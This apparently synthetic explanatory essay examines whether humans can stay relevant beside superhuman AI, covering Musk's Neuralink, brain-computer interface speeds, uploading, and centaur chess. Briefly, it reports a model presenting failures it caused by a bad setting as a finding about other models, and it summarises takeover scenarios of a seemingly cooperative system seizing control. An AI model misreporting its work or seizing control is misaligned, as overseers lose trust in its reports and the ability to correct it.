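# Must Humans Ride Along with AI That Surpasses Them? Competing Views of Human Relevance

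## The claim that humans must ride along, and what it means to be surpassed

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to exceed people at nearly everything useful that a mind can do. Technologists, philosophers and economists disagree about what place humans would then have. The entrepreneur Elon Musk has popularised the view that people can keep a place by attaching themselves to the technology and advancing with it. Pessimists reply that no such attachment will last, because machines that do everything better will sooner or later crowd out the people who hold on to them. Others reject an assumption that Musk and the pessimists share, such as that anyone will build these machines, or that people who are neither useful nor in charge must depend on whatever is.

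Musk gave the claim its best-known wording in July 2019 at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco. He was presenting Neuralink, which he had launched three years earlier to develop a brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. "Even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind," he said, as Verdict reported, but with a fast enough interface "we can actually go along for the ride." Musk had often warned of hostile AI, and here he was saying that harmless AI would leave people behind too. In the fuller quotation in Vice's *Elon Musk announces plan to merge human brains with AI*, he calls merging "not a mandatory thing" for any individual, though important "at a civilization-level scale". Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* reports that he described the company's ultimate purpose as securing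 "humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI".

Musk had made a similar case in Dubai in February 2017, when Fortune (2017) summed up his advice to people who want to stay relevant as "merge with the machines". He said there that a fast link to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem" (*Cyborg Future?*, Space.com). He hoped the link would keep people both useful and in control.

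By early 2026 his hopes were more modest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing him with John Collison, asked why dangerous AI would not follow humans to Mars. Musk answered that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years and that the human share of intelligence would eventually fall below 1%. He wanted to make sure "that humans are along for the ride. We're at least there." In this exchange he based that hope on the AI's values rather than on an implant. His company xAI builds its model, Grok, around the mission of understanding the universe, and he reasoned that anything curious about the universe would want to see how humanity develops. He added that killing everyone would free up material for only a trivial number of extra robots and destroy a great deal of information.

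Patel objected that humans also want to understand the universe and have not helped chimpanzees to spread. Musk pointed to the reserves that people have set aside for chimpanzees. Patel then asked why an AI would not prefer to turn people into something more interesting. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would gain the AI very little. That is a fair reason to expect an AI not to eliminate people, but it gives no reason to expect more than a reserve. Musk conceded that he was offering probabilities, and he did not expect humans to be in charge. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said he thought human control would be gone in ten years.

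The worry is much older than Musk. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines were evolving faster than living things and that people were creating their own successors, which would one day keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs. He called, perhaps not seriously, for the destruction of every machine. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, cited Butler in a 1951 talk in which he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and, at some stage, to take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good explained how machines could come to surpass people. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) recounts his reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines,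 so each generation would build a cleverer one, and people would never need to invent anything after the first. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon after. He also suggested that people might reach superhuman intelligence first by linking themselves closely to computers, which is also the idea behind Neuralink.

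### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the reasoning behind Musk's claim runs as follows.

1. AI will come to exceed people at nearly every useful ability.
2. People will not stop its development short of that point.
3. Whoever falls behind loses both usefulness and control.
4. Without usefulness and control, humans have a good future only if they have a tie to whatever surpassed them.
5. So humans must tie themselves to it.

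The AI predicted in step 1 is usually called *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every useful mental ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition El Louadi and Ben Romdhane repeat, counts scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom among those abilities. This is a higher bar than *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is AI that can carry out any mental task a human can. Musk's version of step 1, in Axios' *Elon Musk*, is that digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence "by a substantial margin". His forecasts, however, usually concern the total amount of intelligence in the world, not how able each system is. A vast number of copies of a system no more capable than a competent clerk might exceed humanity's total intelligence while every good surgeon still had something to add. Machines would have to beat people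 at particular jobs to make them useless, but greater numbers and speed might be enough to take control from them.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone. According to step 4, a good future requires a tie, but that doesn't mean a tie would work. A patient may know that only one drug could cure her and still doubt that it will, and if the drug is also dangerous, she may be right to refuse it. Step 5 needs the further premises that some tie is available and that it will hold for as long as the machines keep improving.

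The pessimist accepts steps 1 to 3 but rejects that addition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion on advanced AI into three camps. The pessimist's view is roughly what the paper calls the extinction doctrine, which holds that humanity loses control of superintelligence and ends up extinct or permanently disempowered. Its adherents describe several ways this could happen, from a sudden takeover by a single system that had seemed cooperative to a slow surrender as AI replaces people in one economic, political and social role after another. On the slow route, the tie between humans and machines can stop benefiting humans without anyone cutting it.

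The other two camps reject the argument at an earlier step. Believers in the *dominance doctrine* expect superintelligence soon and expect its operators to keep it under control, so they deny half of step 3, but only for the first state or company to build such a system. That winner would gain overwhelming power over everyone else, and most of humanity would then have fallen behind other humans. On this view, the five steps are wrong to treat "humans" as a single party. Some adherents of the *replacement doctrine* foresee machines taking over nearly all human work, but expect the economy and the balance between states to survive in recognisable form, with people taking part at least as owners of capital and as consumers. They can accept that humans will become much less useful without conceding that humans will lose control.

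Two computer scientists rejected Musk's claim more plainly when Verdict put it to them in 2019. Noel Sharkey called the implant plan "ludicrous" and said that AI is a tool whose use humans decide, for good or bad, which amounts to rejecting step 3. Toby Walsh disputed step 1. He said that people would never match computers for speed or memory and should "play to our unique, human strengths", including emotional and social intelligence, creativity and adaptability. Walsh added that machines lacked these "now and perhaps always", and his advice depends on whether they always will.

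Step 2 is a claim about politics as much as engineering. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane note that more than 33,000 people signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023, but that companies carried on because they wanted profit and believed a less scrupulous rival would build the technology anyway. Both writers still deny that the course is fixed, since laws and moratoria shape what firms can do. The failed appeal shows that signatures were not enough to stop the race, but it is little evidence of what governments could do if they tried.

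Step 4 may not be the safest of the premises, although it looks like it. If people can live well among themselves, raising children and governing their own towns, then they only need superior machines to leave them alone, which is much less than a partnership. The pessimist will answer that the weaker party seldom gets to choose whether the stronger one leaves it alone. But that answer is about power, and it leaves open whether a good human life requires being useful or in command.

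### Three senses of relevance

Musk speaks of people staying relevant, which can mean several things. People have *practical relevance* if their taking part makes the outcome better. They have *political relevance* if their choices still settle what happens. They have *moral relevance* if they matter for their own sake, whether or not they are useful or in charge.

A retired parent whose old firm runs well without him and whose grown children no longer need his money or advice has lost most of his practical relevance. He still votes and decides how he lives, and his children would be appalled at the suggestion that he no longer matters. A ceremonial monarch may be useful to her country when she opens hospitals and receives ambassadors, but she has no real power because she signs whatever laws parliament sends her. A human official who approves every proposal an AI system makes would likewise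 hold power only in name. An infant has no practical use and no say in decisions, and nobody concludes that its interests count for less, but it survives only because adults who could neglect it choose not to.

Step 3 concerns the first two senses. A machine's superior ability cannot make a person matter less, just as an adult's brilliance doesn't make an infant matter less, but it can leave that person with no protection except the machine's conduct. People who say that AI will make humans irrelevant may mean different losses, so it helps to ask which one. The retired parent and the infant can both live well despite theirs if the people around them treat them well.

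Practical and political relevance are also separable, though step 3 combines them. The owner of a hospital may know nothing of surgery and still set its budget and dismiss its managers. Whether people could have similar authority over superintelligence depends on *control*, the ability to set a system's goals, check what it does, and correct or stop it. Control differs from *alignment*, the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend or value. A well-aligned system might serve people faithfully even if nobody could stop it, and a badly aligned one might do no harm while people are still able to stop it. Anyone who expects to lose control has to rely entirely on alignment, as Musk did in the 2026 interview when he said that people can at least try to give AI the right values.

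In these terms, his 2017 remark promised to save both practical and political relevance. By 2026 he had given up on political relevance, and he argued that humans are worth keeping because they are interesting to watch. This is an odd remnant of practical relevance, and it lasts only until the observer finds something more interesting. Patel raised this problem when he asked about more interesting arrangements of the same atoms. An AI that treated people as mattering in themselves would not need them to be interesting in order to spare them, so anyone who hopes to live safely under machines should hope for that kind of AI.

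### Three ways of riding along

Humans ride along with AI when they keep a place in the future through their connection to a technology more capable than they are. They could merge with it, benefit from it, or have it as their descendant.

*Merging* means joining human minds to machines, by brain implants or by gradual replacement, so that the two advance together. It is the only one of the three that aims to keep people useful and in charge. Musk's main argument for it is that the brain's bandwidth, the rate at which it can send information to a computer, is too low. The futurologist Ian Pearson told Verdict that merging is the only safe route to AI smarter than humans, and that "at least some humans" need direct access to the same intelligence as the smartest AI. But if only a few people merge, everyone else depends on that minority and is surpassed by it as well as by AI.

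*Beneficiaries* stay as they are, and the machines or their owners provide for them. Musk told Patel that the closest thing to a good outcome is probably the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels where vastly superior artificial minds run an economy of plenty and humans live as they please. Beneficiaries don't need any practical relevance, but they do need either the provider's goodwill or an enforceable claim on what it produces, such as ownership or a legal right.

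The third way is to leave *heirs*. Humanity might dwindle or disappear while AI carries forward knowledge, consciousness or whatever else people most value, as children carry something of their parents. Musk, who has elsewhere likened humanity to a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence, came close to this view in the 2026 interview. When Patel suggested that on Musk's account AI would continue the journey on Mars even if something happened to the humans, Musk agreed, but at once added that he was "very pro-human". His hesitation is understandable, because a good future for humanity's heirs is good for humans only in a stretched sense if they are not there to enjoy it. The view's appeal depends on whether AI resembles a child closely enough for its success to console the people it replaces.

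Pessimists object to each for a different reason. In a merged pair, the machine half can keep improving after the brain has reached its limit, until the brain contributes almost nothing. AI systems that provide for humans can stop doing so. And AI heirs may take over the planet without carrying on anything that people cared about.

### Where step 1 stands

All of this depends on machines that do not yet exist. In late 2026, AI matches or beats skilled people at a growing number of tasks and falls short at others. Where it falls short depends a good deal on whether the answer can be checked automatically.

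AI is advancing fastest in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, estimates the *time horizon* of publicly available models. This is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, it now reaches up to 27 hours and doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the horizon would pass a working year, about 2,000 hours, in under two years. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually do at least as well as the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

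In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

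The models did worse on METR's tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap on judgment tasks is narrowing too. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and it rates newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

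The research group Epoch AI ran a more direct experiment by giving models its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None met it, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that called for judgment, so part of Walsh's 2019 list still holds. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the text limit for the models under test too low, so 22% of the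 runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A human still has to catch that kind of mistake, which is a clear case of practical relevance. But Epoch had also dropped basic chart-making from the task set because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

Forecasters draw opposite lessons from this mixture. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their own internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, looks instead at the feedback that Good described. She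 concludes from a METR investigation of Anthropic that AI has probably already doubled the pace of progress there, and calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That compounding would probably require AI to take over choosing research directions as well as coding, and METR's and Epoch's graders marked the models down on similar work.

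## Merging with machines to keep pace

Merging is the most ambitious way of riding along because it would raise people to the machines' level. The inventor Ray Kurzweil set out the idea at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that the brain's capacity is more or less fixed while that of computers grows exponentially, and he expected microscopic robots in the bloodstream to connect the two. Thought would become partly non-biological, and that part would keep growing. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicted that such devices would link the outer layers of the brain to the cloud during the 2030s, and that people would multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. On this account, people keep pace because whatever the machines gain becomes part of their own minds. Kurzweil now also advises Subsense, a company in the field. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining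 a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the firm is developing a brain-computer interface that uses inhaled nanoparticles and needs no surgery.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that humans should merge with AI to avoid conflict. He reasoned that two species will fight if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so people should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He thought that only humanity's self-destruction would prevent superhuman AI. People could either work out how to merge successfully or act as AI's bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to something larger. He used "merge" loosely to include both putting electrodes in the brain and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", though a chatbot would remain a tool outside the person.

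A merger would end the conflict Altman feared only if the machine half had no aims of its own. Otherwise, the alignment problem would persist within the merged being. Any AI that had not merged with a human would also remain a possible rival.

Musk's bandwidth argument is easier to test. It assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type, so that a faster link would let brain and computer work as one. Engineers can measure how fast an implant carries information, and psychologists can measure how fast people produce it.

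### From electrodes to words

Neuralink's first recipient was Noland Arbaugh, whom a swimming accident had left paralysed from the neck down. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE, describes the operation in January 2024. A surgeon cut a disc out of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads studded with electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The electrodes pick up the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal. A device the size of a quarter sends the signals wirelessly to a computer, where a program called a decoder has learned which patterns go with which intended movements. When Arbaugh tries to move the cursor, it moves. The implant detects attempts at movement, a small part of what goes on in a mind.

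Speech decoders work on the same principle. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough trial so far. The participant, Casey Harrell (named in NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*), has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the brain area that controls his lips, tongue and throat. As he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then converts these estimates into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on his voice before the illness can read them aloud.

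Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, held down a full-time job and produced nearly two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. When he read out set sentences, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right. Everyday use was harder. He rated 53% of his sentences as correct at once, corrected another 13% himself and called 26% mostly correct. He could also steer a cursor, though only at 2.9 bits per second. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.)

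Neuralink reports higher speeds, but with less evidence. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) says that several Neuralink users have passed the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people manage with a mouse, one of them within his first week. In October 2026 the company announced a speech trial in which one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week. As the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), about one word in seventeen was wrong, and the company did not say what the participant had been asked to do. According to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, an earlier research team had already reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and another had reached 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000. Recent progress has been mainly in accuracy and endurance.

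By late November 2026, Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants and had permission from US regulators to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage study companies use to seek approval for sale. In *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman stresses that the device remains experimental. The participants have serious neurological conditions, so the trials show how well an implant restores lost abilities but provide little evidence about whether it could give a healthy person new ones.

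Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is further from a product. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* put the company's value at $850 million before it launched. At its launch in January 2026, the company said it would try to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue. If that worked, healthy people who would refuse brain surgery might accept an interface. But Merge Labs has not announced a measured rate of communication with a human user.

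### Ten bits per second

A faster link between brain and computer helps only if the brain has more to send. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, gathered nearly a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task, so striking a key harder while typing adds nothing. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

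People are about as slow when they hardly move, which suggests that slow fingers are not the main limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds absorbed about 18 bits per second. The game of Twenty Questions suggests a similar limit on thought alone. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from about a million, and a player needs a few seconds to think of an item.

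The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister list estimates from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, including one of 39 for speech. Scientific American gives the usual range as 5 to 20. These differences barely change the comparison with machines, since a home internet connection carries 100 million bits per second.

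The implants can be compared with the typist using the same conversion, at five characters per word and one bit per character. The figures below ignore errors.

| Means of communication | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant (Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026)) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Speech implant, everyday use (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 4.7 |
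| Neuralink speech trial, one participant (凤凰网) | 75 | 6.3 |
| Expert typist (Zheng and Meister) | 120 | 10 |
| Spoken presentation (Zheng and Meister) | 160 | 13 |

The best speech implants still carry less than an ordinary voice. For someone who cannot speak, that is an enormous gain. For a healthy person it would be a step down, and even a perfect version might only draw level. Zheng and Meister joke that typing through a Neuralink with a vast number of channels may end up no faster than a phone call, a remark that Jiang (2026) takes up in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*

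Jiang explains why by separating three things that people call bandwidth. The first is how much neural signal an implant can record. The second, which is smaller, is how much information a decoder can extract from that signal. The third, smaller still, is how much the person means to express. A decoder with better access to the brain might detect a word that the user considered and rejected, or a movement that she prepared and cancelled. She still has to decide which of these count as hers, and that takes attention. More electrodes therefore help a great deal at first, because the brain's signals are noisy and clean recordings reduce errors, but they help much less once the limit is how quickly the user makes up her mind.

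*Think Fast*, by the implant maker Paradromics, advertises more than 200 bits per second on the company's own benchmark. But Matt Angle's article on the company's website, *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepts that people perceive and act at less than 50 bits per second. A device with four times that capacity may be more reliable, but its user would not produce enough information to fill it.

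Musk's defenders can better reply that these experiments measure behaviour and may miss a faster stream of thought behind it. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that the neuroscientist called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. But Musk's argument depends on a hidden stream of plans and ideas, and the corrections that keep someone upright while walking are of little use to a computer helping them write a contract. Jiang grants that the size of such a stream is an open question, but doubts that it runs thousands of times faster than behaviour. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, while their electrical rhythms have barely changed, perhaps because the muscles they control still move at about the same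 speed.

Sending information into the brain might matter more than getting it out, since a merged person would want to understand the machine's results. Jiang thinks that stimulation could speed up learning but could not install a skill such as piano playing, which depends on the player's hands, hearing and years of corrected mistakes. He leaves open whether an implant could write facts or concepts directly into the brain, and Kurzweil's millionfold increase depends on something like this.

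### The ten-second judgment

Suppose that a task needs 10 seconds of machine work and 10 seconds of human judgment, 20 in all. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its share falls to a tenth of a second and the total to 10.1 seconds. The pair now works 1.98 times as fast as before. In general, a machine that is *s* times faster speeds up the pair by

20 / (10/*s* + 10),

which approaches 2 as *s* grows but never reaches it. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law: the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the whole. Running many tasks side by side doesn't get round it, since one person still delivers only one judgment every ten seconds.

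A better interface can shorten the human step if the person spends part of it typing. If typing took three of the ten seconds and an implant removed them all, the total would fall to 7.1 seconds and the pair would work 2.8 times as fast as at the start. That gain is useful, but it happens only once, because the person spends the remaining seven seconds thinking.

Even enthusiasts seem to expect that people will still need time to read what an AI produces. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, imagines a morning in 2027 when she wears a headband that turns her thoughts into instructions for an AI agent. She looks at a plot, a paragraph and some equations for ten seconds each, and the software passes on her confusion or annoyance without her typing.

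If the machine could also make the judgment, equally well and 100 times faster, it would finish the whole task in 0.2 seconds, about fifty times faster than the pair. The owner could get most of that speed while keeping the human involved by asking them to judge only one task in a hundred. The average would fall to 0.3 seconds, but the machine would make the other 99 decisions alone.

A merged pair that keeps the human step therefore loses to machines that have none, at least where speed decides the contest, while a pair that shrinks the step keeps up by leaving the person out. How much this matters depends on the work. A medical trial takes months however quickly anyone thinks, so ten seconds of human judgment don't noticeably delay it. Machines also need judgment as good as the person's to win without one, and on open-ended research in late 2026 they often don't have it. Both conditions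 keep the human half of the pair useful for longer, but merging does nothing to make either condition last.

In 2005, Kurzweil expected the non-biological part of thought to predominate eventually. He still called the result human because he saw going beyond limits as characteristic of humans. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* counters that the happy ending Altman hopes for would itself be the extinction of our species. The disagreement is partly about what "human" means, but someone deciding whether to merge has more reason to worry about whether she will still exist afterwards.

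### Uploading and the survival of the person

Some advocates would avoid the dilemma by moving the human mind onto faster hardware. *Uploading* means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain, and nobody knows how much detail it would take. If the model ran 1,000 times faster than the original, the ten-second judgment would take a hundredth of a second and the whole task 0.11 seconds. Unlike an implant, uploading would speed up the judgment while keeping it human, in the sense that it would come from the same memories and way of thinking.

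The philosopher Derek Parfit described the difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an imaginary teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica from new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the scanner and feels sure that he has travelled. In a second version, the scanner leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He can talk to his replica on Mars, but he is unlikely to feel that he will survive as that replica. The replica is the same in both versions, so if he is only a copy in the second, it is hard to see how destroying the original could make him more than a copy in the first.

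Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological continuity rather than personal identity. This continuity is the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits that links someone today with someone later, and he thought any reliable cause of it would do. On this view, being replaced by a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, so an upload would give people what they had reason to want, even if it was not strictly the same person.

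Susan Schneider, a philosopher who writes on AI and the mind, is much less comfortable with this. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues that a person must be more than a pattern of information, because a computer could run the same pattern twice, and two separate beings cannot both be the same person. To survive, a person also seems to need an unbroken path through space and time, and an upload starts somewhere else. She also worries that piecemeal enhancement might at some point end the original person without anyone noticing. Schneider recommends humility about these unsettled questions, and thinks that anyone considering a merger should know that it might kill them.

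Gradual replacement is meant to answer her objection about the broken path. Surgeons would swap neurons for artificial ones a few at a time while the patient stayed awake, and there would never be two copies of the patient. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argued in 2010 that this is the most promising route to surviving an upload, because it is hard to believe that any one neuron makes the difference between life and death. Kurzweil adds that bodies already replace most of their matter, and compares a person to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream.

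These replies make survival plausible but do not guarantee it. Small steps can add up to a complete change. Parfit imagined surgeons gradually replacing a man's cells with copies of Greta Garbo's until nothing of him remained, though nobody could identify the step at which he was gone. Chalmers' case also requires artificial neurons to support consciousness, not just behaviour. If they did not, the patient's consciousness might fade while her body kept reporting that she felt fine.

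Even a successful upload would keep the limits of the original mind, however fast it ran. A mediocre chess player with a thousand years to think about a move would still miss things that a grandmaster sees at a glance. To keep up as machines improved in design as well as speed, the upload would need a larger memory, then new ways of reasoning, and eventually perhaps new motives. Each change would weaken the links that Parfit thought worth preserving. People survive great changes between the ages of five and fifty, so change alone need not amount to death, but an upload trying to keep pace with machines would have to change faster than people do.

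### Depending on the maker

A merged person would rely on a company for part of her mind. This kind of dependence has already caused problems for people with implants. Second Sight, an American firm, stopped supporting its artificial retinas around 2020, leaving more than 350 blind people with devices in their eyes that nobody would repair. In Australia, Rita Leggett had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures, and she came to feel it was part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, surgeons removed the device although she wanted to keep it. These patients could live without the functions they lost. Someone who had moved most of her reasoning into a device would have far more to lose, so its maker could charge her more to keep it working.

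Even if the company stays solvent, whoever updates a decoder can change how it interprets its user's signals, and the user may be unable to tell. Harrell's language model already chooses the most likely words for him, which is harmless while he can read the screen and correct it. But the headband Bashkansky imagines sends instructions automatically, so a company that wanted to nudge its user's choices could alter how the device turns her thoughts into words. She might also want to keep some thoughts from the company. Card and colleagues gave Harrell a privacy mode that stops the system recording his data, but a commercial device will have one only if its maker chooses to include it or the law requires it.

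Attackers could exploit the same access. In a 2016 paper, Laurie Pycroft and colleagues called the unauthorised control of a brain-stimulating implant "brainjacking" and warned that an attacker might cause pain or alter a patient's emotions and impulses. An implant that only reads brain signals could not do this directly, but it could leak them. The interface Kurzweil envisions must also write to the brain, so it would carry both risks.

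Altman's essay contains an unintended warning about who would be in charge. He argued that the merge had already begun because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel, and he admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. This does not resemble a team whose members look after one another. The companies behind those feeds profited from holding his attention, though he could still put the phone down. He now leads OpenAI, one of the companies building the most capable AI, which also has a financial stake in his interface firm, Merge Labs. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (dataojitori, 2026) dates OpenAI's lead investment in the firm to January 2026 and treats it as a commercial step toward the merge he had predicted. These business interests do not make him wrong about merging. But a customer who merged in order to keep control would need an enforceable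 right to refuse updates, to choose who repairs the device, and to disconnect it without losing the abilities she had come to depend on, and the last of these may be impossible to guarantee.

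## What a person adds to a more capable machine

People can work with a machine without an implant. A doctor can read an AI's suggestion on a screen, compare it with her own opinion and decide which to follow. This is a milder hope than Musk's, because the person only has to contribute something the machine lacks, rather than match its speed or intelligence. Chess players tested this idea early, since computers overtook them early.

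### Chess teams

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov in a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player used a PC running a chess program during the game. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalled that the programs caught tactical blunders, which left the players free to think about strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month before the León match, but with computers they drew 3–3, because the programs calculated equally well for both players.

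In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, whose ratings, listed in ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), were at club level. They used three computers and beat teams of grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" the machines to look deeply into the right positions.

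The economist Tyler Cowen explains in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) that the human on such a team, known as a centaur, usually decided which program to trust when two of them disagreed. People could also stop a program from wasting time on unpromising moves, but they seldom won by having better ideas about chess than the computer.

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that centaurs consistently took first place in eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although programs were already stronger than any human. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate games from those years. Freestyle players took 42 of the top 50 places for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but their average error was slightly larger than that of lone computers. However,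 Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that a program running by itself on 32 processors finished first in the qualifier for the sixth tournament.

It is harder to say when the human contribution ended. In 2014, Anson Williams and his helpers won a two-month event for thirty experienced freestyle players, according to Nickel's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Some people could evidently still get more out of their computers than others, though this doesn't show that they would have beaten a top program playing alone. In a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted as *Gwern about centaurs*, the writer Gwern estimated that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. Cowen, who had promoted centaurs as a model for future work, wrote in 2024 that programs had for years been too strong for the human's role to make sense.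 Choosing between programs has since become useful again, because a combination of up to ten differently trained systems can outplay the chess program AlphaZero alone, but another program now does the choosing. Gwern and Cowen were judging mainly from the strength of the programs, as the largest freestyle series had ended in 2008. Their conclusion that the centaur era is over is very plausible, but no tournament result establishes when it ended.

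### When a weaker partner helps

Suppose a doctor and an AI system diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right about 70 and both are wrong about 5. Only the AI is right about 20, and only the doctor is right about the remaining 5. The AI therefore diagnoses 90 patients correctly and the doctor 75. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 95 right, so the doctor could still add five correct diagnoses despite being less accurate overall.

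The doctor has to act as referee herself, and she isn't perfect. Say that she overrides the machine in a share *a* of the 5 cases where only she is right, and in a share *b* of the 20 where only the machine is right. The team then scores

90 + 5*a* − 20*b*.

If she overrides at random, *a* and *b* are equal, and she spoils four right answers for every wrong one she fixes. Tossing a coin in those 25 cases would lower the score to 82.5 on average. To improve on the machine, she must be more than four times as likely to override it when she is right as when the machine is right. If she overrides it in 80% of the cases where she is right and 10% of the cases where it is right, the team scores 92. If the 10% rises to 30%, the team scores 88, which is worse for patients than using the machine alone.

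She therefore needs a sense of where the machine goes wrong. She may have seen it miss a certain drug reaction, or noticed something about the patient that nobody typed into the record. Her confidence in her own diagnosis is a poor guide, because she probably felt confident in many of the 20 cases too.

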